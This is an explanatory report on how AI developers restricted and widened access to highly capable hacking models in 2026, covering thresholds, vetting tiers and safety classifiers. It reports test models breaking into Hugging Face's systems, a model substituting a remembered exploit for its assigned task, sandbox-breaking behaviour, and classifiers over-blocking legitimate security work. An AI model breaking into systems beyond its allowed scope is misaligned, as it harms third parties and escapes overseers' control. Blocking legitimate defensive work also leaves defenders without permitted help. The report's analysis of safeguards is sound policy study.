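In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws in Firefox 147, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited one. Opus 4.6 had found a set of crashes in the browser but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of these crashes and asked it to pick a promising one and write an exploit. The model reliably picked the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from, and used others when Anthropic removed those two. The test copied Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer sandbox, so none of these exploits would have taken over a real user's computer by itself.

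Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, although no formal threshold required it to. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold the model did not result from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's written policy for dangerous models. Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model itself and the automation of AI research, and had concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low.

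In May, Anthropic said it was still holding back models of this class because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm. It said it would release such models generally once it had much better safeguards. On this reasoning, whether a model is safe to release depends on how good its safeguards are as well as how capable it is.

OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, which Wang and colleagues tested. With OpenAI's standard filters on, the model made no progress on exploits. The filters stopped it before it took any action in 88% of cases, and in the rest it only explored its surroundings. But the researchers used their ordinary instructions and did not try to trick the filters, which is the first thing a determined attacker would do. The result is good evidence that the filters stop people who openly ask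 for an exploit, but it does not refute Anthropic's claim about stronger attackers.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI had thresholds for hacking ability written into its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

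OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

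In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. In March it gave the same rating to GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The rating required OpenAI to add safeguards, but the public could use both models. OpenAI instead restricted access to a separate variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it released in April.

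GPT-6 Astra was the first model to go higher. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for the model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, because a model this capable could cause harm before its release. OpenAI had recently seen this risk when other models of its own, taking the ExploitGym test with their normal safeguards off, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

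By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. Its perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence for this, because the model had probably seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same version of V8, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test.

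This problem affected other tests less. OpenAI gave the two models 22 challenges on software similar to its own internal systems, where all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 17.5%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used a revised version of the benchmark and set no time limit.

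OpenAI's experts also tested Astra by hand, and these results match the wording of the threshold most closely. Astra built an attack on a well-protected browser that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user full control. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and one browser and one operating system are a small sample, so the rating required some judgement.

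Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the public. The general version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, and blocks requests to create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and approved users of Daybreak Blue were to get them later. OpenAI acknowledged at a press briefing that the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

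OpenAI argued that it could release a Critical model because its safeguards had improved enough to match the model's capabilities. In one test, the company tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for Sol. It still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch these.

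Reaching a threshold doesn't determine how a developer releases a model. OpenAI rated both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical, but it released Astra to the public and GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. The rating determines how strong OpenAI's safeguards have to be, but the company itself judges whether they are strong enough, and it has a commercial interest in deciding that they are.

### Promote, manage or deny

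The policy researchers who proposed differential access in 2025 described three options, each with a drawback. "Promote access" reaches the most defenders, but the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. "Manage access" keeps some oversight but requires vetting and paperwork, which can slow down legitimate defenders. "Deny by default" gives the best protection against misuse, but it leaves everyone outside a small group unprepared if a hostile state steals the model or builds its own. The researchers call that danger an "offensive overhang".

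They set out six steps for choosing between the options:

1. Measure the model's cyber capabilities, including what other people could build on top of it.
2. Set a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software.
3. Select defenders who can help reach the goal.
4. Choose one of the three options.
5. Plan how the organisations involved will adopt and use the model.
6. Build the technical controls, such as identity checks and monitoring.

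For the first step, the researchers recommend a scale based on AISI's, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (as skilled as a well-resourced state). A model's best score in any area determines its level, so a model that is poor at most kinds of hacking but excellent at one still counts as dangerous. OpenAI's thresholds serve roughly the same purpose as this first step, but they don't cover which defenders a release is supposed to help, or with what.

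The researchers also sketched four schemes, most of which have a partial counterpart among the programmes of 2026:

| Scheme | Option | How it would work | Closest programme of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote | Start-ups and security companies get early access and funding to build tools for critical infrastructure | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which subsidises the defenders themselves |
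| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage | Many vetted researchers use dual-use functions under monitoring | Trusted Access for Cyber; Cyber Verification Program |
| Rapid response force | Manage | A small group of central defenders looks for flaws in important software | Project Glasswing |
| Attack testing as a service | Deny by default | The model's owner, possibly a government, keeps it and stages mock attacks for others | No close match; Claude Security also provides a service without direct use of the model |

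Project Glasswing fits two of the options. Its purpose and membership match the rapid response force, which the researchers classed as managed access. But in April, nobody outside Anthropic and about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview for any purpose, which is much closer to denial by default. OpenAI aimed for managed access from the start. In the spring, DIGIT described OpenAI's approach as "controlled but wide access", with identity checks on users and capabilities released gradually. Google's Fairwind is also managed access, on a larger scale than Glasswing.

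Astra combines two options in one model, since OpenAI promotes the general version and manages access to the advanced functions. The researchers had anticipated this, noting that safeguards can limit what a model will do for its users in practice, which can make a dangerous model suitable for wider release. But the public still has the same underlying model, so anyone who defeats the safeguards gains the access OpenAI meant to reserve for people it had approved.

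### Is it only publicity?

Schneier called Project Glasswing a PR play, much as sceptics had said of GPT-2 in 2019. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release may attract customers and investors who want the most powerful system. Outsiders could normally check such a claim by trying the model, but they can't if it is withheld. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says governments wanted independent verification for this reason. AISI was well placed to provide it because it had run the same tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

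AISI's results show that Anthropic did not make the capability up. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack that no earlier model AISI tried had completed. A newer version did better a month later, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It completed the company network test in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed the industrial simulation, which its predecessor had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts.

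The academic benchmarks support the same conclusion, but they are not fully independent of Anthropic. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. It also ran Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, a benchmark whose authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, assessed most of the successful attacks on ExploitGym, but only Anthropic's assessed those by Mythos Preview. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 attacks, Anthropic's wrongly accepted two, and OpenAI's made no mistakes. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that every model received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions.

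Details like these can't explain why Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic also ran, succeeded on only 15. They could explain some of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 120.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depended on the target. In ExploitGym, it succeeded on 17 flaws in the browser engine V8 with protections on, while GPT-5.5 succeeded on three. ExploitBench, which also leaves V8's protections on, shows a similarly wide gap. Against the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 did better with or without protections. Anthropic was right that its model could do serious damage, but the publicity around Mythos Preview made it seem more exceptional than it was. GPT-5.5, which the public could already use behind filters, had comparable skill against other targets.

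The tests can't show Anthropic's motives, and a company can want the publicity and still be right about the danger. The harder problem is that AISI and the academics could test Mythos Preview only because Anthropic let them, and a developer with a weaker case for withholding its model could refuse to give outside testers access.

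## Which organisations and people get early access?

A developer that restricts a model must decide who can still use it. It can choose the organisations whose software matters to the most people, or it can let anyone apply and then check who they are. Anthropic chose its partners in April 2026, while OpenAI had been checking applicants' identities since February. By December both companies used both methods. Their positions on independent researchers had also reversed, so that someone working alone could apply for looser safeguards on Anthropic's strongest models but not on OpenAI's.

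### How Anthropic picked its partners

Anthropic itself chose the launch partners for Project Glasswing. They were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and the bank JPMorganChase. All except the bank supply technology that other organisations depend on, such as chips, cloud services and security software. Anthropic argued that fixing flaws in these suppliers' code also protects the many organisations that use it and, through them, billions of people. Mosk points out that all the launch partners have their headquarters in the United States.

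Anthropic did not name the 40-odd other organisations, and said only that they build or maintain critical software infrastructure. If open-source maintainers wanted the model, Anthropic directed them to a separate programme, Claude for Open Source. Other organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios.

On 2 June Anthropic announced early access for about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries. Many work in industries that had few members in the April group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many are also vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits that maintain code for lots of other organisations. Each one had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic also considered how much damage an attack could do, and said a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic.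 It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That estimate favours suppliers over the organisations they supply. An attack on one city's waterworks could kill people and still fall far short of 100 million, while a flaw in control software that thousands of waterworks use might reach it. Favouring suppliers makes sense if the aim is to fix as much shared code as possible with few participants. But Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at the figure or publish the new partners' names, so outsiders can't check how well the choices fit the test.

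Some independent observers accepted the need to limit access to a small group. The developer Simon Willison does so in the title of *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Schneier called the launch a PR play, but Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares the restriction, with reservations, to the responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged.

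But this method is too slow to meet the expected need. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations in two months, and at that rate it would take more than 80 years to reach even 100,000.

### How OpenAI checks identities

OpenAI designed Trusted Access for Cyber to admit many more people. It began verifying individuals in February. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Besides identity, OpenAI considers other evidence that a user is legitimate, which it calls trust signals.

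OpenAI objected in principle to choosing defenders by hand, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, as saying "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria, which software could increasingly apply without a person making each decision.

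The practical half of the objection is strong, because no company can study hundreds of thousands of applicants one by one. But knowing who somebody is gives only weak evidence of what they will do. An identity check deters criminals who don't want their real name on an account. It does much less against a thief who has stolen a verified user's password, or a verified user who turns to crime, so OpenAI also monitors what verified users do.

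OpenAI did pick winners for its most permissive models. It launched GPT-5.4-Cyber only for vetted users and did not at first offer it to US government agencies. Three weeks later it gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure, choosing applicants by their importance, much as Anthropic did. OpenAI's objection to picking winners therefore applied mainly to ordinary defensive work, where a mistake about one user does less harm.

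### Judging a defender by importance and ability

The policy researchers who proposed differential access in 2025 recommended judging each defender on two scales, criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much the digital world or essential services depend on the organisation, measured by things like market share, the number of users, and how many other businesses would suffer if it failed. Maturity covers both how well the organisation protects itself and whether it has the staff to use an AI tool.

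The researchers also set a minimum for everyone. A defender should have reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, some way of overseeing how its staff use the model, and a record of dealing with incidents. Above that minimum, they distinguished three types of defender:

| Type | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone Defender | High | High | Makers of operating systems, cloud providers, large security companies | Highest |
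| Low-Maturity Critical Actor | High | Low | Many operators of power, water and transport systems | Highest, with extra help |
| Force Multiplier | Lower | High | Independent researchers, universities | Next |

They profiled Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco as examples of Keystone Defenders, and all six were among Anthropic's launch partners 11 months later, with the Linux Foundation representing Linux. They also listed government cybersecurity agencies, which Anthropic did not include among its launch partners. The analyst firm ABI Research noted that Glasswing largely left governments out.

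A browser maker such as Google is a clear Keystone Defender. One fix to Chrome protects people worldwide, and the company's security staff can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. The researchers conceded that such companies would adopt AI tools anyway, because they have the money and a strong incentive, but feared that attackers might adopt them sooner. They suggested that AI developers could agree on a standard period, such as 90 days, in which major software makers would use a new tool on their own systems before others got it.

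A rural hospital is harder to classify. Its patients depend on it completely, but it has far fewer of them than Chrome has users, and it may have no full-time security staff. It is best described as a Low-Maturity Critical Actor because of the service it provides. By Anthropic's estimate of people affected, the hospital would fall far below most of the June partners, but the company that makes its patient-record software might come close to them.

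For such organisations, the researchers recommended going through suppliers, such as equipment makers and companies that run security for many clients, though they developed this advice for the energy industry. They also doubted that finding software flaws was the most urgent job. They reviewed five attacks on critical infrastructure, mostly energy systems, and the main cause of all five was misconfiguration, meaning that someone had set up a system badly. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the intruders got in through a remote-access account that needed only a password, a weakness that a model reading source code would not have found. If hospitals are similar, they need someone to check their settings at least as much as they need access to Mythos.

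Applying is also harder for a hospital than for Google. On OpenAI's form for subsidised access, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can explain what they protect and how the credits would help them find and fix flaws. Those are reasonable questions, but a hospital without a security team may not know the answers, and hospitals like that need the help most.

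Independent bug hunters search other companies' software for flaws, often for bug bounties, the rewards many companies pay for valid reports. Good ones are highly skilled, but hardly anyone depends on any particular one, so they are Force Multipliers. Their collective output is large. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one published vulnerability in 2024. The researchers worried that such a large and scattered group would be hard to supervise, and expected its members to be among the first to lose access if models suddenly became more dangerous. This is roughly what happened in April 2026, when Anthropic left independent bug hunters out of Glasswing.

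### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In October Anthropic opened its strongest models to applicants it had not picked. Its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered one level of access to the less restricted Opus and Sonnet models, now has three tiers. Each tier includes Mythos-class models, with safeguards that vary by tier. The rules below were in force by December.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Number of users | Target time for a decision |
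|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, triaging and validating flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations; individuals only for themselves | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though demand has made reviews slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

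Defense Access is the tier for most defenders, including critical infrastructure operators, maintainers and bug hunters. An individual needs a paid subscription and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must prove that it is a registered business or public body, describe its security work and confirm that it has basic account protections.

Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence of competence. An established testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm that has neither must have been in business for at least a year, describe its services publicly, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own attack-testing team must show that the company runs a serious security programme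 and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

These rules put independent bug hunters at an odd disadvantage. A firm can use one credit in the vulnerability catalogue as its proof for Red Team Access, but an individual with 50 credits can't apply for that tier. Anthropic lets individuals validate flaws but reserves exploit development for organisations, though a working exploit is often what convinces a sceptical company that a flaw is serious. The best defence of the rule is that an organisation can run background checks on its employees and control their computers, which has little to do with skill.

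Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must have authority to test systems such as power grids and must explain which activities the Red Team tier would block. Running such a system isn't enough to qualify. Members of Project Glasswing, however, move into Specialized Access for current models without a new review.

In October Anthropic listed the main reasons why it might turn an organisation down:

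- **The nature of the work.** The programme is for defence, so a company whose main business is something else may not be eligible.
- **Verification.** Anthropic has to be able to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
- **The legal environment.** Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capability to another use, and whether a government could force the organisation to hand over access.
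- **The customers.** Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass the capability on or put it to another purpose.

Higher tiers also require more of applicants. Unsuccessful applicants may try again after seven days. Those that qualify only for a lower tier than they requested get the lower tier while the review continues.

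The rule about customers suits a defensive programme but is hard to apply. The National Security Agency, named as a Keystone Defender in the 2025 research, protects American government systems and also breaks into foreign ones. Anthropic lets government teams apply for Red Team Access, and it has to judge what each applicant will really do. Its list has factors to weigh and no fixed thresholds, which makes the rules harder to game but may leave a rejected company unsure what to change.

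OpenAI's system now looks much the same. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Under the rules in force at the end of November, individuals can apply only for Blue, Red is for organisations, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. Among other things, OpenAI weighs the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion is close to what the researchers called criticality, and hard to reconcile with the objective criteria OpenAI promised in April.

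Blue has also become less useful to individuals. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but individuals with Blue get the same safeguards as the general public on GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, includes the company's newest Mythos model.

### Who was left out, and why

Anthropic's restrictions fell unevenly on different groups, and most of them eased over the year:

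| Group | April 2026 | June 2026 | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Almost all excluded | Almost all excluded, unless many others relied on their code | May apply for access |
| Open-source maintainers | Most excluded, with a separate application route | Most excluded, but a priority for later expansion | May apply for Defense Access as individuals |
| Independent researchers | Excluded | Excluded | May apply for Defense Access only |
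| Foreign bodies | No launch partner had its headquarters outside the US | Some admitted, from more than 15 countries | May apply, subject to the legal environment |
| Firms controlled from China or Russia | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Admitting a small firm usually protects few people, while every added organisation takes staff time to vet and is another place from which access could leak. Most small firms also benefit from the patches that Glasswing partners release. If a firm writes its own software, though, nobody else is likely to check that software.

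Anthropic at first required participants to keep their findings confidential. This made the exclusion worse, because a partner that learned of a threat could not warn others. Anthropic dropped the requirement after critics said it could leave smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Participants may now share their findings if they follow responsible disclosure.

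The commercial objection is harder to answer. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and for months they had a tool that competing start-ups could not buy. ABI Research considered it practical to begin with the largest companies because they can deal with the most damaging threats, but warned that this would further entrench their market power. A developer could reduce the problem by admitting a few small security companies in the first round, as the 2025 researchers suggested with their accelerator for start-ups.

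Open-source maintainers are numerous, and an AI developer can't easily tell which ones to trust. A contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust and then hid a backdoor in the software, which was discovered in 2024. A respected position in a project doesn't prove good intentions. Large partners could also search open-source code on the maintainers' behalf.

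But maintainers have to deal with the results. If a company with Mythos Preview sends a volunteer 30 reports, the volunteer has to check them and fix the bugs with weaker tools than the company used to find them. Leaving maintainers out reduces some risk at the start of the process, but it adds work at the slowest stage, when reports are checked and bugs are fixed. For widely used projects, it is probably better to give maintainers access at the same time as the companies that send them reports.

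Independent researchers are hard to supervise because there are so many of them, and a stolen account is harder to notice when it belongs to one of them than when it belongs to a company with its own security staff. They also have the skills to misuse a model that refuses fewer requests. But they have long found flaws that vendors missed in their own products, and they have no reason to play down an embarrassing one. Many have years of responsible reports on public record, which is better evidence of character than most applicants can offer. This is a reason to admit the proven ones early, and it makes their complete exclusion from Glasswing look too strict. The exclusion also changed which software they chose to search.

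Among foreign organisations, European banks complained the most about access. JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview from the start, but euro-area banks still could not in May, as Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank said in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026). He called the model a game-changer and told banks that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction". He said they should search for flaws with the tools they had and treat minor ones as urgent, since Mythos could combine several into a serious attack.

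Germany's chief banking supervisor, Michael Theurer, wanted European governments to ask Anthropic or the US administration for access, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. Banks have a better claim than most excluded organisations because they depend on complex systems, some decades old, and can't rely on an American software company to fix all of them.

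The argument for starting in the United States is mostly practical, since an American developer can vet American companies more easily, and patches from Apple or Cisco protect their foreign customers too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic planned to give access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. According to GARP, an association of risk managers, the US government ordered Anthropic that same month to suspend foreign nationals' access to the newer Mythos 5. Euro-area banks still had no access to Mythos in July, when the ECB wrote to their chief executives about AI risks, according to Euronext.

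Instead of Mythos Preview, the banks could use GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had offered them for testing their systems, analysing code and simulating attacks (Payment Expert, 2026). GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, so the banks' disadvantage was smaller than the alarm about Mythos suggested.

Before Glasswing existed, Anthropic already excluded firms controlled from China or Russia. It refused to serve customers in either country, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, from those countries, wherever the company operates. The ban also applies to Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder.

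Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A company subject to such demands can't guarantee that it will use a model only for defence. Anthropic also feared that these companies would use its models' answers to train competing models.

The ban also harms people outside those countries. The excluded firms include Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky, whose products have many users abroad. A flaw in a Lenovo laptop endangers a Brazilian school as much as a Chinese one. The ban also covers a European manufacturer with a Chinese majority owner, even if its software runs only in Europe. Chinese firms can use Chinese models instead, but until August those models were well behind Mythos Preview at building exploits.

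This exclusion has the strongest security argument of all, at least for direct use of the model, but the argument is weaker for withholding the results. In August Anthropic argued that the risk is much lower when a customer receives only a specific output, such as a patch, and cannot instruct the model. Someone with access could in principle find flaws in Huawei's or Lenovo's products and send the company finished fixes. But even a fix reveals where the flaw is, and an intelligence service that can demand a company's data could also demand the fix before most users have installed the update.

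## How is access widened without releasing the full capability?

Even a generous vetting programme leaves out most of the people who write and run software. To reach more of them, AI developers offer some of a restricted model's capabilities and withhold those that help attackers most. They release a public version with filters, switch off some filters for verified users, build the model into products that return only a finding or a patch, and let security firms run it for clients.

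### A public model with filters

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 relies on safety classifiers, which also screen for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions). When a classifier flags a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch, according to The Hacker News (2026). Later that month, the US government ordered that foreign nationals be cut off from both models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

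Anthropic designed the cyber classifier to catch exploit writing and the other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving from one machine to the next. According to Anthropic, anyone can still use its public models to review code, look for flaws in their own source code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. Analysing malware or checking whether a flaw is exploitable may set off the filters.

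Opus 4.8 built a couple of working exploits in the Firefox experiment by Xiao and colleagues, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) slightly overstates the model's limits when it reports that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests it receives. But Opus 4.8 was far behind Mythos Preview in that experiment, and it has its own safeguards in normal use, so an attacker caught by the classifier loses a lot of capability.

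It is less clear how many attackers the classifiers catch. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), more than 1,000 hours of testing did not produce a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on almost any request. This is reassuring, but an attacker who wants one exploit needs only a trick that works for that exploit. The classifiers also stopped Fable 5 in an internal test of cyber tasks, though nobody tried to evade them.

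In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*, Andrew Rubin, head of the security company Illumio, predicted that attackers would ignore the filters and "go straight after the capability itself". He was partly right, since by the end of August attackers could download GLM-5.3 and weaken its refusals. But the filters still keep attackers from using newer and stronger models, which is most of what a filter on a hosted model can do.

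### What the filters block by mistake

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to err on the side of blocking. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes sessions unrelated to security, such as writing letters or working on spreadsheets. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns people with routine security tasks to expect "high fallback rates".

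Attackers are rare, so most of the people the classifiers interrupt are harmless. Suppose that in a hypothetical 1,000 sessions, one belongs to an attacker and the classifiers interrupt 40. Even if they catch the attacker, the other 39 interrupted sessions belong to harmless users.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a bug report that quotes an exploit could trigger them even if the user didn't type the exploit. The rest of the conversation then stays with Opus 4.8 unless the user switches back, and even then the earlier text can trigger the classifiers again. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets no substitute answer unless its developer has arranged for one.

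TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* gives an example from Fable 5.1, the September update. The model had set up an Amazon cloud account itself. When it was then asked to connect to a server there, the classifier treated the simple request as high-risk activity and sent it to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that it wrongly blocked requests more often in cybersecurity than in other fields. In September the company charged for some requests that it blocked before the model answered, but only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which did not include cybersecurity.

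Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that more than half of Fable 5.1's cyber blocks were unnecessary.

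The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends even the clumsier early filters. Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos 5, so without Fable 5 ordinary users would realistically have had Opus 4.8 all the time, and Fable 5 sent them back to it in only about 5% of cases. This argument is good for most users but weak for security professionals, who trigger the filters far more often. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks defended the release on other grounds, telling Help Net Security that a capability in the hands of only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry", whereas a public model lets everyone check their own code.

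More precise filters will avoid blocking people who only want to connect to a server, but they will still block penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, because that is the kind of work the filters are designed to block. To allow this work, a developer has to know who the user is.

### Fewer blocks for verified users

OpenAI's Daybreak programme relaxes the safeguards in two steps. OpenAI normally guards against cyber misuse by screening requests with filters outside the model and by training the model to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue switches off the outside filters on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders. They use it to find flaws, analyse malware, respond to break-ins and check patches. Daybreak Red provides different models, trained specially for security work, that refuse much less.

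In August OpenAI measured how often each arrangement would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, getting round a login or turning an ordinary user's rights into full control:

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

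The test consists of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue's poor result is weak evidence of how it handles malware analysis or patch checking. The test does show that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses nearly all of these requests without the filters. An attacker who got past the filters would still have to overcome the model's own refusals.

One of OpenAI's examples was a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote it, and the other three arrangements refused. A penetration tester might use the program to show a client how much an intruder could steal, but a thief could use it to take over accounts, because a stolen cookie can let someone in without a password.

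The test measures willingness to help more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench within the usual limit of 300 turns. Sol was also better at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. Red offered only a modest gain in August for defenders whose requests Sol doesn't refuse.

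OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. OpenAI says the model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity.

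The gap between the tiers was as wide as before. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and failed one, which implies there were about 20. Astra, used through Daybreak Blue, refused every task.

Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is fair for anyone who has only Blue and must prove that a flaw is exploitable, but less convincing for the everyday defensive work that Blue allows.

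Verification also has to happen before the user needs access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer, Hugging Face's incident responders could not use frontier models to deal with the attack, according to Alex Goller of Illumio. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, he credits Daybreak Blue with closing that gap. But it does so only for companies that have already joined, and even a two-day review is slow during a break-in.

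OpenAI says it also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

### Findings without the model

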